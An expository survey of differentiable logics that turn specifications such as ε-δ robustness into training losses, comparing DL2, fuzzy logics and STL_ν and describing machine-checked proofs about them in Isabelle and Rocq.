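# Machine-Checked Proofs About the Logics Used to Train Neural Networks

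## Specifications, loss functions and proof assistants

A differentiable logic is a rule that translates a logical formula into a real-valued function, which can then serve as a loss for training a neural network. The formula, called a specification, states how the network should behave, for instance that a slight change to an image must not change the network's output much. The function measures how far the network is from behaving that way. Engineers use such losses because networks that learn only from examples often violate requirements that the examples don't express. But the translation can be faulty. A poor choice of arithmetic for "and" can give a loss of zero when one of the two conditions it joins fails, or provide no gradient for one of them. Since 2022 researchers have therefore proved properties of these translations with proof assistants, which are programs that check every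 step of a mathematical proof. They mainly use Isabelle and Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025.

### Why a good fit to data is not enough

A neural network is a function $f_\theta : \mathbb{R}^m \to \mathbb{R}^n$ whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters or weights. A network that reads handwritten digits might take 784 pixel values and return ten scores, one per digit. To train it, one needs a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is lower when the output is closer to the correct one. Given examples $(x, y)$ from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, standard training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

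$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y; f_\theta)\big]$$

Gradient descent approaches such weights step by step. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Each step moves the weights in the opposite direction by the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. A requirement that does not appear in the loss does not influence the weights, so the trained network satisfies it only by luck.

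The specification that most of this literature uses as its example is ε-δ robustness. Fix an input $\hat{x}$. Every input within $\varepsilon$ of it must produce an output within $\delta$ of the output at $\hat{x}$:

$$\forall x.\; \|x - \hat{x}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(\hat{x})\|_\infty \le \delta$$

The norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the permitted inputs fill a cube around $\hat{x}$, called the ε-cube. The formula covers every point in the cube, but a data set contains at most a handful of them, so an average over the data can be excellent even when the formula is false.

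A network with one weight can fit its training data perfectly and still violate the specification. Let $f_\theta(x) = \theta x$, let the only training example be $\hat{x} = 1$ with target 3, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$. The weight $\theta = 3$ fits this example exactly, but moving the input from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by 0.3, which exceeds $\delta$. The specification holds only if $|\theta| \le 2$.

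Real networks fail just as thoroughly. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and reached 97.6% accuracy. They then ran Marabou, a verifier that exhaustively searches an ε-cube, on a random sample of test images. They tested classification robustness, a close relative of ε-δ robustness that requires the correct digit to keep the highest score. With pixel changes of up to 0.2, Marabou refuted the property for every image, without any timeouts. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) regard this failure to learn the property as the biggest obstacle to verification, ahead of the computation the verifier requires.

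### Training against the worst input

Property-driven training puts the specification into the loss. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write the objective as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(x, y; f_\theta) + (1-\lambda)\max_{x' \in \mathbb{B}(x;\varepsilon)} [\![\varphi]\!](x, x', y; f_\theta)\Big]$$

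where $\mathbb{B}(x;\varepsilon)$ is the ε-cube around $x$, and $[\![\varphi]\!]$ is the loss that the differentiable logic computes from the formula $\varphi$ (lower is truer). The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between fitting the data and obeying the formula. The maximum does the work of "for all": if the input with the highest loss satisfies $\varphi$, then so does every other input in the cube.

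Nobody can compute that maximum exactly during training, so the usual method is projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues proposed for the inner search. It starts at some point in the cube. Holding the weights fixed, it repeatedly moves the *input* in the direction that raises the loss and clips any coordinate that has left the cube back to the boundary. This finds an input with a high loss, though not necessarily the highest. Training then holds that input fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights to reduce the loss there.

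In the one-weight example, the logical loss can be the amount by which the output change exceeds $\delta$, or zero if it does not. With $\theta = 3$, a search that starts at 1.08 finds a small violation and moves uphill to the edge of the cube, 1.1, where the violation is 0.1. A search that starts at 1.02 finds zero loss and zero gradient, so it does not move. After the first search, the weight update lowers $\theta$, but the prediction loss still pushes it towards 3. If the prediction loss is the squared error $(\theta - 3)^2$ and the two losses have equal weight, training settles at $\theta = 2.95$, where the specification is still false. Training brings $\theta$ down to 2 only if the logical loss has at least twenty times the weight of the prediction loss.

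*Vehicle* (2024), which describes a programming language for network specifications, warns that training with a differentiable logic does not guarantee that the finished network satisfies its specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) classes this method as the weakest form of property-based training. Alternatives such as certified training give stronger guarantees for robustness, but they usually support only a narrow range of properties.

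The weaker method is more general. Many specifications have the form $\forall x.\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$, where $P$ picks out a region of inputs and $Q$ is a condition on the output. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) describes the same two steps for this wider class. The first searches the region where $P$ holds for the input with the highest loss, and the second trains the parameters to reduce that loss. The condition $Q$ can be complicated. In ACAS Xu, a widely used benchmark based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, one requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dangerously near. Flinkow and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a disjunction, since the network must instead advise weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. Training on this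 requirement needs arithmetic for "or". Fuzzy logics, DL2 (2019) and STL_ν (2020) each supply different arithmetic for the connectives, and the machine-checked proofs are about this arithmetic.

### The properties at stake

Suppose that a network has two outputs. Robustness at a given input is then a conjunction $A \wedge B$, where $A$ stands for "the first output moves by at most $\delta$" and $B$ for the same condition on the second output. Let the losses $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which the movements of the two outputs exceed $\delta$, with zero for no excess. A lower loss means that the condition is closer to being true. Three candidates for the loss of $A \wedge B$ are the sum $a + b$, the maximum $\max(a, b)$ and the product $ab$.

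Boolean adequacy is agreement between the number and the ordinary true-or-false reading. For losses of this kind it means that the loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. The sum and the maximum both pass. The product fails: with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$ it is zero, although $A$ is false. (It would do for "or", where one satisfied half is enough.)

A loss of 0 for true and 1 for false is adequate but useless for training, because it is flat everywhere except at a jump. This is why continuity (no jumps) and differentiability (a gradient exists) also matter. The sum is differentiable in $a$ and $b$ everywhere. The maximum is continuous but has a kink where $a = b$, and even $a$ by itself has a kink at the border between satisfaction and violation. In practice occasional kinks do little harm, and *Vehicle* guarantees only a loss that is differentiable almost everywhere.

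In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to adequacy at zero. They argue that in practice the loss never reaches exactly zero, so a theorem about that value does not explain why lowering the loss should bring a network closer to its specification. They also find it odd that two almost identical networks should receive opposite verdicts because one is just inside the limit and the other just outside. They propose a logic in which satisfaction comes in degrees.

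Shadow-lifting concerns how each half of a conjunction contributes to the gradient. Let $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$. The maximum is 0.5, and a small change in $b$ leaves it at 0.5, so its partial derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. A training step then works only on the first output, and $A$ overshadows $B$. With the sum, both partial derivatives are 1 and both outputs improve together. Shadow-lifting is usually stated for truth values, where higher is truer (here $-a$ and $-b$), and requires that raising the truth value of any one conjunct raises that of the conjunction. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) states a weaker version in Rocq, which requires positive partial derivatives only where all the conjuncts have the same positive value. Flinkow and colleagues state the stronger version for the logic in their 2026 paper,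 with positive partial derivatives at all finite values.

The remaining two properties, soundness and completeness, belong to a calculus, which is a set of rules for deriving one formula from others by manipulating symbols. A formula $A$ numerically entails a formula $B$ when the loss of $B$ is never higher than the loss of $A$. A calculus is sound if every entailment it derives holds numerically. For example, a familiar rule derives $A \wedge A$ from $A$. This rule is sound if "and" is the maximum, since $\max(a, a) = a$. If "and" is the sum, the loss goes from $a$ to $2a$, so a calculus with this rule is unsound. A calculus is complete if it can derive every entailment that holds numerically. With the sum, $A \wedge B$ entails $B \wedge A$, because addition does not depend on order. A calculus whose only rule was to drop one half of a conjunction would be sound but incomplete, because it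 could not derive this entailment.

The papers use "soundness" both for a property of calculi and for Boolean adequacy, meaning agreement with Boolean logic. In their slides *On Taming Differentiable Logics*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues use it for agreement with Boolean logic. By 2026, nearly the same group called that property adequacy and was proving the soundness of sequent calculi. The theorem that Flinkow and colleagues label "Soundness" in 2026 is Boolean adequacy. Capucci and colleagues apply both "sound" and "complete" to the loss, which is sound if a low loss guarantees satisfaction and complete if a satisfying network has a low loss. It is safest to say "Boolean adequacy" for agreement with Boolean logic and to keep "soundness" and "completeness" for calculi.

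### What a proof assistant checks, and what it leaves to trust

In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, people write definitions and theorems in a formal language, and the software helps them build proofs in a logical calculus. A verifier like Marabou instead takes one trained network and looks for inputs that break a property. The proofs about differentiable logics concern the translation from formula to loss.

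A small part of the software, the kernel, determines whether a proof is accepted. According to the Rocq manual, users call tactics, programs that search for or assemble pieces of a proof, to build a "proof term", a complete formal record of the argument. The kernel then checks that this term proves the stated theorem. A buggy tactic can waste a user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem past a correct kernel. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that systems like Isabelle need not store whole proofs. They treat "theorem" as a protected data type whose values can come only from axioms and inference rules, so anything of that type must have a proof. This saves memory, but it leaves a sceptic with no certificate to run through a separate checker.

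Kernels can have bugs. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), a post on Paulson's blog, describes how Ramana Kumar "refuted" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, in the proof assistant Lean. The proof exploited an error in Lean's kernel, and an independent checker accepted it too. The post adds that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs. Proof assistants can also have bugs outside the kernel. Isabelle's "sorry" command lets a user skip a proof and come back to it, and the final build of a project should reject any file that still contains the command. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) announced that the December 2025 release did not reject such files under its default settings, and that a corrected release had replaced it.

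Trusting a machine-checked proof also means trusting any axioms it uses. For example, Rocq's core logic does not include the principle that every statement is either true or false, and libraries of real analysis generally add axioms that supply it. Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which makes them easy to inspect.

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its readers take it to mean. Paulson considers this the most important concern, especially when the definitions model something in the real world, because proofs based on wrong definitions mean nothing. Affeldt and colleagues give an example in their slides. They wanted to state Boolean adequacy for logics whose truth values range over an open interval, which has no greatest or least value to stand for "true" and "false". One attempt added $+\infty$ and $-\infty$ as these values. The theorem was proved, but it was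 vacuous, because no formula ever takes either value.

Another choice is how to represent one logic inside another. Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, describes the two main ways, with examples in Isabelle. In a deep embedding, formulas are data. One declares a type whose members are atoms, conjunctions and so on, then defines a function that computes the meaning of each formula from its parts, for instance $[\![p \wedge q]\!] = [\![p]\!] + [\![q]\!]$. In a shallow embedding, there is no separate syntax, so a formula is its meaning, and "and" is a name for the operation that adds two functions. Shallow embeddings need less machinery, and Benzmüller conjectures that their lightest form suits some reasoning tasks better. He also shows that Isabelle can automatically prove that the two kinds agree for a simple modal logic.

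The choice between a deep and a shallow embedding determines which theorems one can state about a differentiable logic. For example, "the loss of every formula is zero exactly when the formula is true" is a claim about all formulas. The natural proof is by induction on how a formula is built, which requires the syntax to be represented in the proof assistant. Affeldt and colleagues therefore use a deep embedding in Rocq, with one type of expressions and a separate translation function for each logic. Their syntax represents the neural network as an arbitrary function from vectors to vectors, so a theorem about the translation holds whatever the weights are, even as training changes them.

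## 2019 to 2023: logics that compute a loss, analysed by hand

Most of the arithmetic that proof assistants later checked comes from three papers from 2019 and 2020, all worked out by hand. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) turns constraints on a network into a loss by adding and multiplying violations. Fuzzy logics are decades older, but van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) examined which of them give useful gradients in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. STL_ν comes from robotics, where Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) wanted a better reward for reinforcement learning and presented their work in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*.

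The same small example illustrates all these logics. A network has two outputs, $a$ and $b$, and the specification is "$a \le b$ and $a \le 1$". For some input the network returns $a = 1.3$ and $b = 1.1$, so the first condition fails by 0.2 and the second by 0.3. Lowering $a$ reduces both violations, while raising $b$ reduces only the first.

### DL2: adding and multiplying violations

DL2 gives every constraint a loss that is never negative, where lower is truer. The basic constraints compare two terms $t$ and $t'$, which can be any real-valued expressions that are differentiable almost everywhere, such as a network's outputs. The rules are

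$$L(t \le t') = \max(t - t', 0), \qquad L(t \ne t') = \xi\,[t = t'],$$

$$L(\varphi \wedge \psi) = L(\varphi) + L(\psi), \qquad L(\varphi \vee \psi) = L(\varphi)\cdot L(\psi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a positive constant, and $[t = t']$ is 1 if the terms are equal and 0 otherwise. The formula $t = t'$ means "$t \le t'$ and $t' \le t$", and $t < t'$ means "$t \le t'$ and $t \ne t'$".

In the example, the loss is $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. Later papers flip the sign so that higher values mean truer, as in the other logics, and the truth value becomes $-0.5$. The derivative of this value with respect to the truth value of each condition is 1, so both conditions influence training. Gradient descent lowers $a$ twice as fast as it raises $b$, because $a$ appears in both conditions.

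Fischer and colleagues state only one theorem about the translation, Boolean adequacy. It follows by induction on the formula, because a sum of two violations is zero only when both are zero, and their product is zero only when at least one of them is zero.

Negation is harder, because a satisfied constraint has zero loss no matter how large the margin. Suppose $a = 1$. The constraint $a \le b$ has zero loss both for $b = 1.1$ and for $b = 5$. Its negation, $b < a$, has a loss of 0.1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the negation's loss can't be computed from the original loss alone. DL2 therefore rewrites the formula before translating it. It turns "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B", and continues inwards until it reaches comparisons it can reverse.

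The arithmetic also departs from ordinary logic when a formula is repeated. "A and A" has twice the loss of A, so stating a requirement twice doubles its weight in training. "A or A" has the square of A's loss. For "$a \le b$ or $a \le 1$" the loss in the example is 0.06. Its derivative is 0.3 with respect to the first violation and 0.2 with respect to the second, so training pushes harder on the condition that is closer to satisfied, which is reasonable for "or".

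Fischer and colleagues search for inputs that break a constraint $\varphi$ by minimising $L(\neg\varphi)$. By their theorem, a value of zero means that the search has found such an input. The gradient is then zero too, so the search can stop at an input that only slightly violates $\varphi$. Maximising $L(\varphi)$, as Flinkow and colleagues do, would continue towards the input that violates it most.

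A counterexample to robustness must be close to the original input and produce a bad output, so $L(\neg\varphi)$ adds an excess distance to a quantity computed from the network's scores. These two terms can differ greatly in size, and the optimiser then greedily reduces only one of them. When the permitted region is a simple convex set such as a cube, a ball or a line segment, DL2 avoids this problem by removing the condition on the input from the loss and using projection to keep the search inside the region.

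### Fuzzy logics and their missing gradients

In a fuzzy logic, truth values run from 0, completely false, to 1, completely true. Conjunction is a *t-norm*, a function $T$ on pairs of truth values that is commutative, associative and increasing and satisfies $T(1, u) = u$. The version that van Krieken and colleagues study takes $1 - u$ as the negation of $u$, and gets disjunction from the rule that "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)". If A and B have truth values $u$ and $v$, the four logics that matter here are:

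| Logic | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(u, v)$ | $\max(u, v)$ |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(u + v - 1, 0)$ | $\min(u + v, 1)$ |
| product | $uv$ | $u + v - uv$ |
| Yager, $p \ge 1$ | $\max\big(1 - ((1-u)^p + (1-v)^p)^{1/p},\, 0\big)$ | $\min\big((u^p + v^p)^{1/p},\, 1\big)$ |

With $p = 1$ Yager's logic is Łukasiewicz's, and as $p$ grows it approaches Gödel's.

Van Krieken uses a network's confidences as the basic truth values. Suppose the network is 90% confident that one object is a chair and 95% confident that a second object is part of it. It gives the second object 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". The background knowledge is the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. With the product operators, the derivative of the rule's truth value is largest with respect to the "cushion" confidence, at 0.77, compared with 0.43 for "armrest". Training therefore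 mainly makes the network more confident that the second object is a cushion, as a person would probably conclude.

Classical fuzzy logic has no comparisons between real numbers, so papers on robustness had to add them. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) gives $a \le b$ the truth value $1 - \max(\tanh(a - b), 0)$, where tanh maps any violation to a value between 0 and 1. In the example, $a \le b$ gets 0.80 and $a \le 1$ gets 0.71.

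Van Krieken and colleagues identify two ways an operator can fail to provide a gradient. It can be "single-passing", meaning that at most one input has a nonzero derivative at a time, or its derivative can be zero across a region of inputs.

Gödel's minimum is single-passing. In the example it has derivative 1 for $a \le 1$ and 0 for $a \le b$, so a training step lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. Training with the minimum can also get stuck. For the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", with truth values 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B and C, gradient ascent raises A until it reaches 0.5. Beyond that point "not A" sets the minimum, so the gradient reverses and pushes A back down. The formula stays near 0.5, although making both A and C true would satisfy it completely. In van Krieken's experiments with this formula, gradient ascent found a full solution from 88.8% of random starting points.

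Łukasiewicz conjunction has a strong derivative, 1 for each conjunct, when $u + v > 1$, but is constant at zero otherwise. With $n$ conjuncts, the gradient is nonzero on only $1/n!$ of the possible inputs, which for ten conjuncts is less than one in three million. It is zero where the violations are large, which is where a gradient would help training most. Fischer and colleagues had made the same objection to an earlier system, Probabilistic Soft Logic. If the constraint is "$x_0 = 1$ and $x_1 = 1$" and both numbers start at 0.2, that system's gradient is zero, while DL2's loss moves both numbers upwards. Yager's logic reduces the problem. At $p = 2$, the gradient for two conjuncts is nonzero on $\pi/4$ of the inputs, about 79%, but this fraction also falls quickly as the number of conjuncts grows.

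The product has some gradient unless a conjunct is exactly 0, but that gradient can be too small. The derivative of $uv$ with respect to $u$ is $v$, so if both conjuncts are at 0.1, each gets a derivative of only 0.1, although the conjunction is almost completely false. Taking the logarithm fixes this by turning the product into $\log u + \log v$, whose derivative with respect to $u$ is $1/u$, which is large when $u$ is small. But the result is no longer between 0 and 1, so it can't be put inside another fuzzy connective. Van Krieken and colleagues use it only for a "for all" at the front of a formula. In effect, it adds up losses of the form $-\log u$, much as DL2 adds violations.

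The example also shows how Boolean adequacy can fail. Both conditions are false, so "$a \le b$ or $a \le 1$" is false. Yet Łukasiewicz disjunction combines their partial truth values into $\min(0.80 + 0.71, 1) = 1$, which means completely true. Yager's disjunction with $p = 2$ also gives 1, while the product gives 0.94 and the maximum gives 0.80.

The choice of implication also affects how training corrects a violated rule. Suppose a network identifies an object as a raven that is not black, violating the rule that all ravens are black. Training could make the network more confident that the object is black or less confident that it is a raven. The second correction is usually right, because most non-black things are not ravens. But Gödel's implication, which is 1 if $u \le v$ and $v$ otherwise, where $u$ is the truth value of the premise and $v$ that of the conclusion, has no gradient with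 respect to $u$, so training with it can only make the first correction. Łukasiewicz implication, $\min(1 - u + v, 1)$, has gradients of equal size for $u$ and $v$ when the rule is violated, so it leads to both corrections equally. Robustness training largely avoids this choice, because the search stays within the region where the premise holds.

### STL_ν: a weighted average of the conjuncts

Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on signals over time, for instance that a robot must keep returning to two places. Its quantitative version assigns each basic condition a real number that is positive if the condition holds and negative if it fails. A condition $a \le b$ gets $b - a$, so the two conditions in the earlier example have truth values −0.2 and −0.3. Negation flips the sign. The traditional conjunction is the minimum, here −0.3, so again only $a \le 1$ receives a gradient.

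Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem, and they invented shadow-lifting as the cure. Their definition requires positive derivatives only where all the conjuncts have the same nonzero truth value. They replace the minimum by a smooth weighted average with a parameter $\nu > 0$. Write $u_{\min}$ for the lowest of the truth values $u_1, \dots, u_M$, and let $\tilde u_i = (u_i - u_{\min})/u_{\min}$. Then

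$$A_M(u_1, \dots, u_M) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sum_i u_{\min}\, e^{\tilde u_i}\, e^{\nu \tilde u_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu \tilde u_i}} & \text{if } u_{\min} < 0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\sum_i u_i\, e^{-\nu \tilde u_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu \tilde u_i}} & \text{if } u_{\min} > 0,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } u_{\min} = 0. \end{cases}$$

When some conjunct fails, $\tilde u_i$ is 0 for the worst conjunct and negative for any better one, so the weight $e^{\nu \tilde u_i}$ is 1 for the worst and smaller for the better ones. The average uses $u_{\min} e^{\tilde u_i}$ instead of $u_i$ because a large positive $u_i$ could pull the average above zero and make a failed conjunction look satisfied. As $\nu$ grows, the weights of the better conjuncts shrink and the operator approaches the minimum. Disjunction is defined using conjunction and negation.

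For the example with $\nu = 1$, the lowest value is −0.3 and $\tilde u$ for $a \le b$ is $-\tfrac13$. Since $e^{-1/3} \approx 0.717$, the conjunction is

$$\frac{(-0.3)(0.717)(0.717) + (-0.3)}{0.717 + 1} \approx -0.26.$$

Its derivative is about 0.23 with respect to the truth value of $a \le b$, and about 0.73 with respect to that of $a \le 1$. Both conditions now influence training, the worse one more strongly. The next table compares all the logics on the example, with $p = 2$ for Yager's.

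| Logic | "and" | derivative for $a \le b$ | derivative for $a \le 1$ | "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2, as truth value | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.06 |
| minimum and maximum | −0.3 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| STL_ν, $\nu = 1$ | −0.26 | 0.23 | 0.73 | −0.24 |
| Gödel | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| product | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Yager | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1 |

With the smooth average, making one condition truer can make the conjunction less true. If $a \le 1$ stays at −0.3 while $a \le b$ improves from −0.3, the conjunction rises to about −0.249 when $a \le b$ is at −0.036, then falls back to −0.3 as $a \le b$ becomes very true. So once $a \le b$ is nearly satisfied, the conjunction's derivative with respect to it is negative, and training pushes weakly against it. Varnai and Dimarogonas knew this and showed that no operator with all the properties they wanted could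 avoid it.

Despite this, their printed formula for the derivative with respect to a conjunct other than the worst is positive everywhere. It omits part of the quotient rule, and in the example it gives 0.47 instead of 0.23. The error doesn't affect their theorem, because they use the formula only to show that the derivative tends to zero as $u_{\min}$ does, which is also true of the correct derivative.

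A condition counts as satisfied when its truth value is at least 0. If the value is exactly 0, the condition's negation also has the value 0, so both count as satisfied.

The same paper proves that no conjunction can have the correct sign, be idempotent (meaning that "A and A" has the value of A) and be smooth everywhere. Suppose $A_2$ is such a conjunction of two conditions. Then $A_2(0, u) = 0$ for every positive $u$, because the conjunction changes sign when the first condition does. The derivative with respect to $u$ at $(0, 0)$ is therefore zero, and so is the other derivative, by the same argument. Smoothness would then make $A_2(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ zero to first order, but idempotence requires it to be $\epsilon$. STL_ν is therefore only "weakly smooth", meaning that its gradient may jump where two or more conjuncts tie for the lowest value.

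### Why no conjunction can have everything

Another conflict, which has had more influence on later work, is that a conjunction cannot be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once if it is differentiable where its conjuncts are equal. Associativity means that "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)".

The proof takes a few lines. Let $f(x, y)$ be the truth value of a conjunction whose conjuncts have truth values $x$ and $y$. Suppose that $f$ is differentiable at $(p, p)$, with partial derivatives $d_1$ and $d_2$ there. By associativity and idempotence,

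$$f(f(x, p), p) = f(x, f(p, p)) = f(x, p).$$

Now differentiate the two ends with respect to $x$ at $x = p$. Since $f(p, p) = p$, the inner and the outer $f$ on the left both have derivative $d_1$, and the chain rule gives $d_1 \cdot d_1$. The right-hand side gives $d_1$. Therefore $d_1 = d_1^2$, which means that $d_1$ is 0 or 1. The same calculation for the second argument gives $d_2 = d_2^2$. Finally, idempotence requires $f(x, x) = x$, and differentiating this gives

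$$d_1 + d_2 = 1.$$

So one derivative is 1 and the other is 0. Shadow-lifting needs both to be positive, which is impossible.

If $f$ is also commutative, the two derivatives must be equal, so each is ½. But associativity and idempotence require each derivative to equal its own square, and ½ does not. A commutative, associative and idempotent conjunction therefore can't be differentiable at $(p, p)$. The minimum, for example, has all three properties and has a kink wherever its arguments are equal.

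Varnai and Dimarogonas reached the conclusion by another route, in a short remark about three conjuncts. They compare the truth values $\{1, 1, 1 + \epsilon\}$ with $\{1, 1 + \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon\}$. Associativity, commutativity and idempotence allow repeated values to be dropped, so both conjunctions reduce to that of $\{1, 1 + \epsilon\}$ and must be equal. But they add that the second should be higher. If the conjunction is differentiable near $\{1, 1, 1\}$ and each derivative there is $d > 0$, the first set gives about $1 + d\epsilon$ and the second about $1 + 2d\epsilon$. The remark doesn't state that this step needs differentiability, but the argument is correct with that assumption.

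In 2023 *Logic of Differentiable Logics* reported that the proof "fails within LDL", the framework it introduced, and left the claim as a conjecture. By 2026 Affeldt and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, were citing the claim as proved by Varnai and Dimarogonas.

DL2's addition is associative and shadow-lifting but not idempotent, because its two derivatives are both 1 and so add up to 2. The product isn't idempotent either. STL_ν is idempotent and has derivatives of ½ and ½ at equal values, so it can't be associative. If a third condition with truth value −0.3 joins the example and $\nu = 1$, combining all three at once gives −0.278. Combining the −0.2 with one −0.3 first, then combining the result with the other, gives −0.284, and combining the two −0.3s first gives −0.265. The loss therefore depends on the bracketing, so STL_ν has a separate conjunction for each number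 of conjuncts, and a compiler must not regroup them.

### One syntax for all the logics

By 2023 these logics were hard to compare because their languages differed as much as their arithmetic. DL2 handled "for all" in the training procedure rather than in the formula. The STL_ν paper defined no quantifiers over inputs, and van Krieken's defined them only over finite domains. None of the three could state robustness in full. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* supplied a common language, LDL, with real numbers, vectors, functions, network variables and quantifiers. Every expression has a type, and a vector's type includes its length. In a specification for images with 784 pixels, a reference to a 785th pixel is a type error, which software can report before training starts.

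A single translation function turns LDL expressions into numbers. Most of its clauses, such as those for arithmetic, vectors and function application, are the same for every logic, and only those for truth values, comparisons and connectives change. In this translation, DL2's losses became truth values from $-\infty$ to 0, so that higher is truer in every logic. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so disjunction now needs a minus sign, and the later version for any number of disjuncts needs a factor that alternates between 1 and −1.

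A shared language makes it possible to state a theorem once and prove it for each logic. The main theorem is that if a formula's value equals that of "true", the formula is provable in LJ, a standard calculus for intuitionistic logic, extended with a rule that decides comparisons between given numbers. The authors call this soundness. It serves the same purpose as Boolean adequacy but uses provability in place of truth, because no procedure can decide the truth of every formula with quantifiers.

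The proofs go by cases on the outermost symbol of the formula. Negation complicates this because in Gödel logic "not A" has the value 1 when A has the value 0, so the proofs must also show that a formula with value 0 is refutable. They establish the two statements together, each with the help of the other. That makes fourteen cases for Gödel logic and another fourteen for the product. Most are a few lines long and nearly identical, so it is easy to copy one with a wrong detail or leave one out.

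The theorem for DL2 covers "and", "or" and quantifiers, but its proof has no case for "or", and the lemma about comparisons treats only equality. These gaps are easy to fill, since a product is zero only if one of its factors is. The proofs for Gödel and product logic also have no case for "or". Omitting it is risky because that case fails in Łukasiewicz logic, for example when 0.80 and 0.71 combine to make 1. The paper notes that Łukasiewicz logic breaks the theorem, but attributes the problem to implication.

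A paper's arguments can also be inconsistent with its definitions. To show that the converse of the theorem fails, the paper uses "not $5 \le 3$", which is provable and should have the value 1. It gives $5 \le 3$ the value 0.75, so the negation gets 0.25. But the paper's own tanh formula gives $5 \le 3$ a value of about 0.04. The value 0.75 fits a different formula, based on the relative difference $(5 - 3)/(5 + 3)$, which *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* adopted a year later. The conclusion still holds, because the negation is below 1 under either formula.

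The definition of "for all" has a more serious flaw. The authors want the value of the formula at the worst input $x_{\min}$. They define it as the limit of the integral

$$\int_{\mathbb{B}(x_{\min};\gamma)} p(x)\, g(x)\, dx$$

as the radius $\gamma$ of the ball shrinks to zero, where $p$ is the probability density of the inputs and $g(x)$ is the truth value at $x$. But if $p$ and $g$ are bounded near that point, the integral shrinks to zero along with the ball. In DL2 zero means true. So the false statement "for all $x$, $1 \le x^2$", with $x$ normally distributed, comes out true, and the theorem for DL2 fails as written. Dividing the integral by the probability of the ball would repair the definition. The proofs don't run into the problem because they simply treat the value as a minimum.

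The 2023 paper also has a table of which logics are smooth, associative, shadow-lifting and so on, supported by citations and informal explanations instead of proofs. The table lists STL_ν as shadow-lifting, citing Varnai and Dimarogonas. But their definition requires a positive derivative only at points where the conjuncts are equal, while the 2023 paper's requires one wherever the conjuncts' values are nonzero, and STL_ν doesn't satisfy that. For example, with one conjunct at −0.3 and the other at 0.5, the derivative with respect to the second is about −0.05. Affeldt and colleagues restored the restriction to equal values when they stated the property for their Rocq proofs.

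## 2022 to 2025: a temporal-logic loss proved correct in Isabelle

The earliest machine-checked proofs about a logical loss came from the University of Edinburgh in 2022 and concerned a logic about time. Two years earlier, Craig Innes and Ram Ramamoorthy had extended DL2's approach to requirements on a robot's movements, such as "don't tip the cup until you are above the bowl". In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, Chevallier and Whyte (2022) compared the 2020 paper with its Python code and found that the two did not match. The paper gave $a \ne b$ a loss of 1 or 0, while the code treated it as "$a < b$ or $b < a$". The code also lacked the paper's loss for "until". Innes and Ramamoorthy also never mentioned in the paper that a robot's path ends, which changes the meaning of several temporal operators.

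The Edinburgh group therefore defined the logic, the loss and the loss's derivative in Isabelle, proved that the loss matches the logic and that the derivative is correct, and used Isabelle to generate the training code.

### A logic for paths that end

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTL$_f$, describes how a few numbers change over a finite list of time steps. The numbers might be an object's coordinates or its distance from an obstacle. Basic formulas compare two of them, using $\le$, $<$, $=$ or $\ne$. Besides "and" and "or", the main operators are:

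- $\Box\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\Diamond\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathcal{N}\varphi$ ("next"): there is a next step, and $\varphi$ holds there.
- $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ ("until"): $\varphi$ holds at every step before $\psi$ first holds. If $\psi$ never holds, $\varphi$ must hold to the end.

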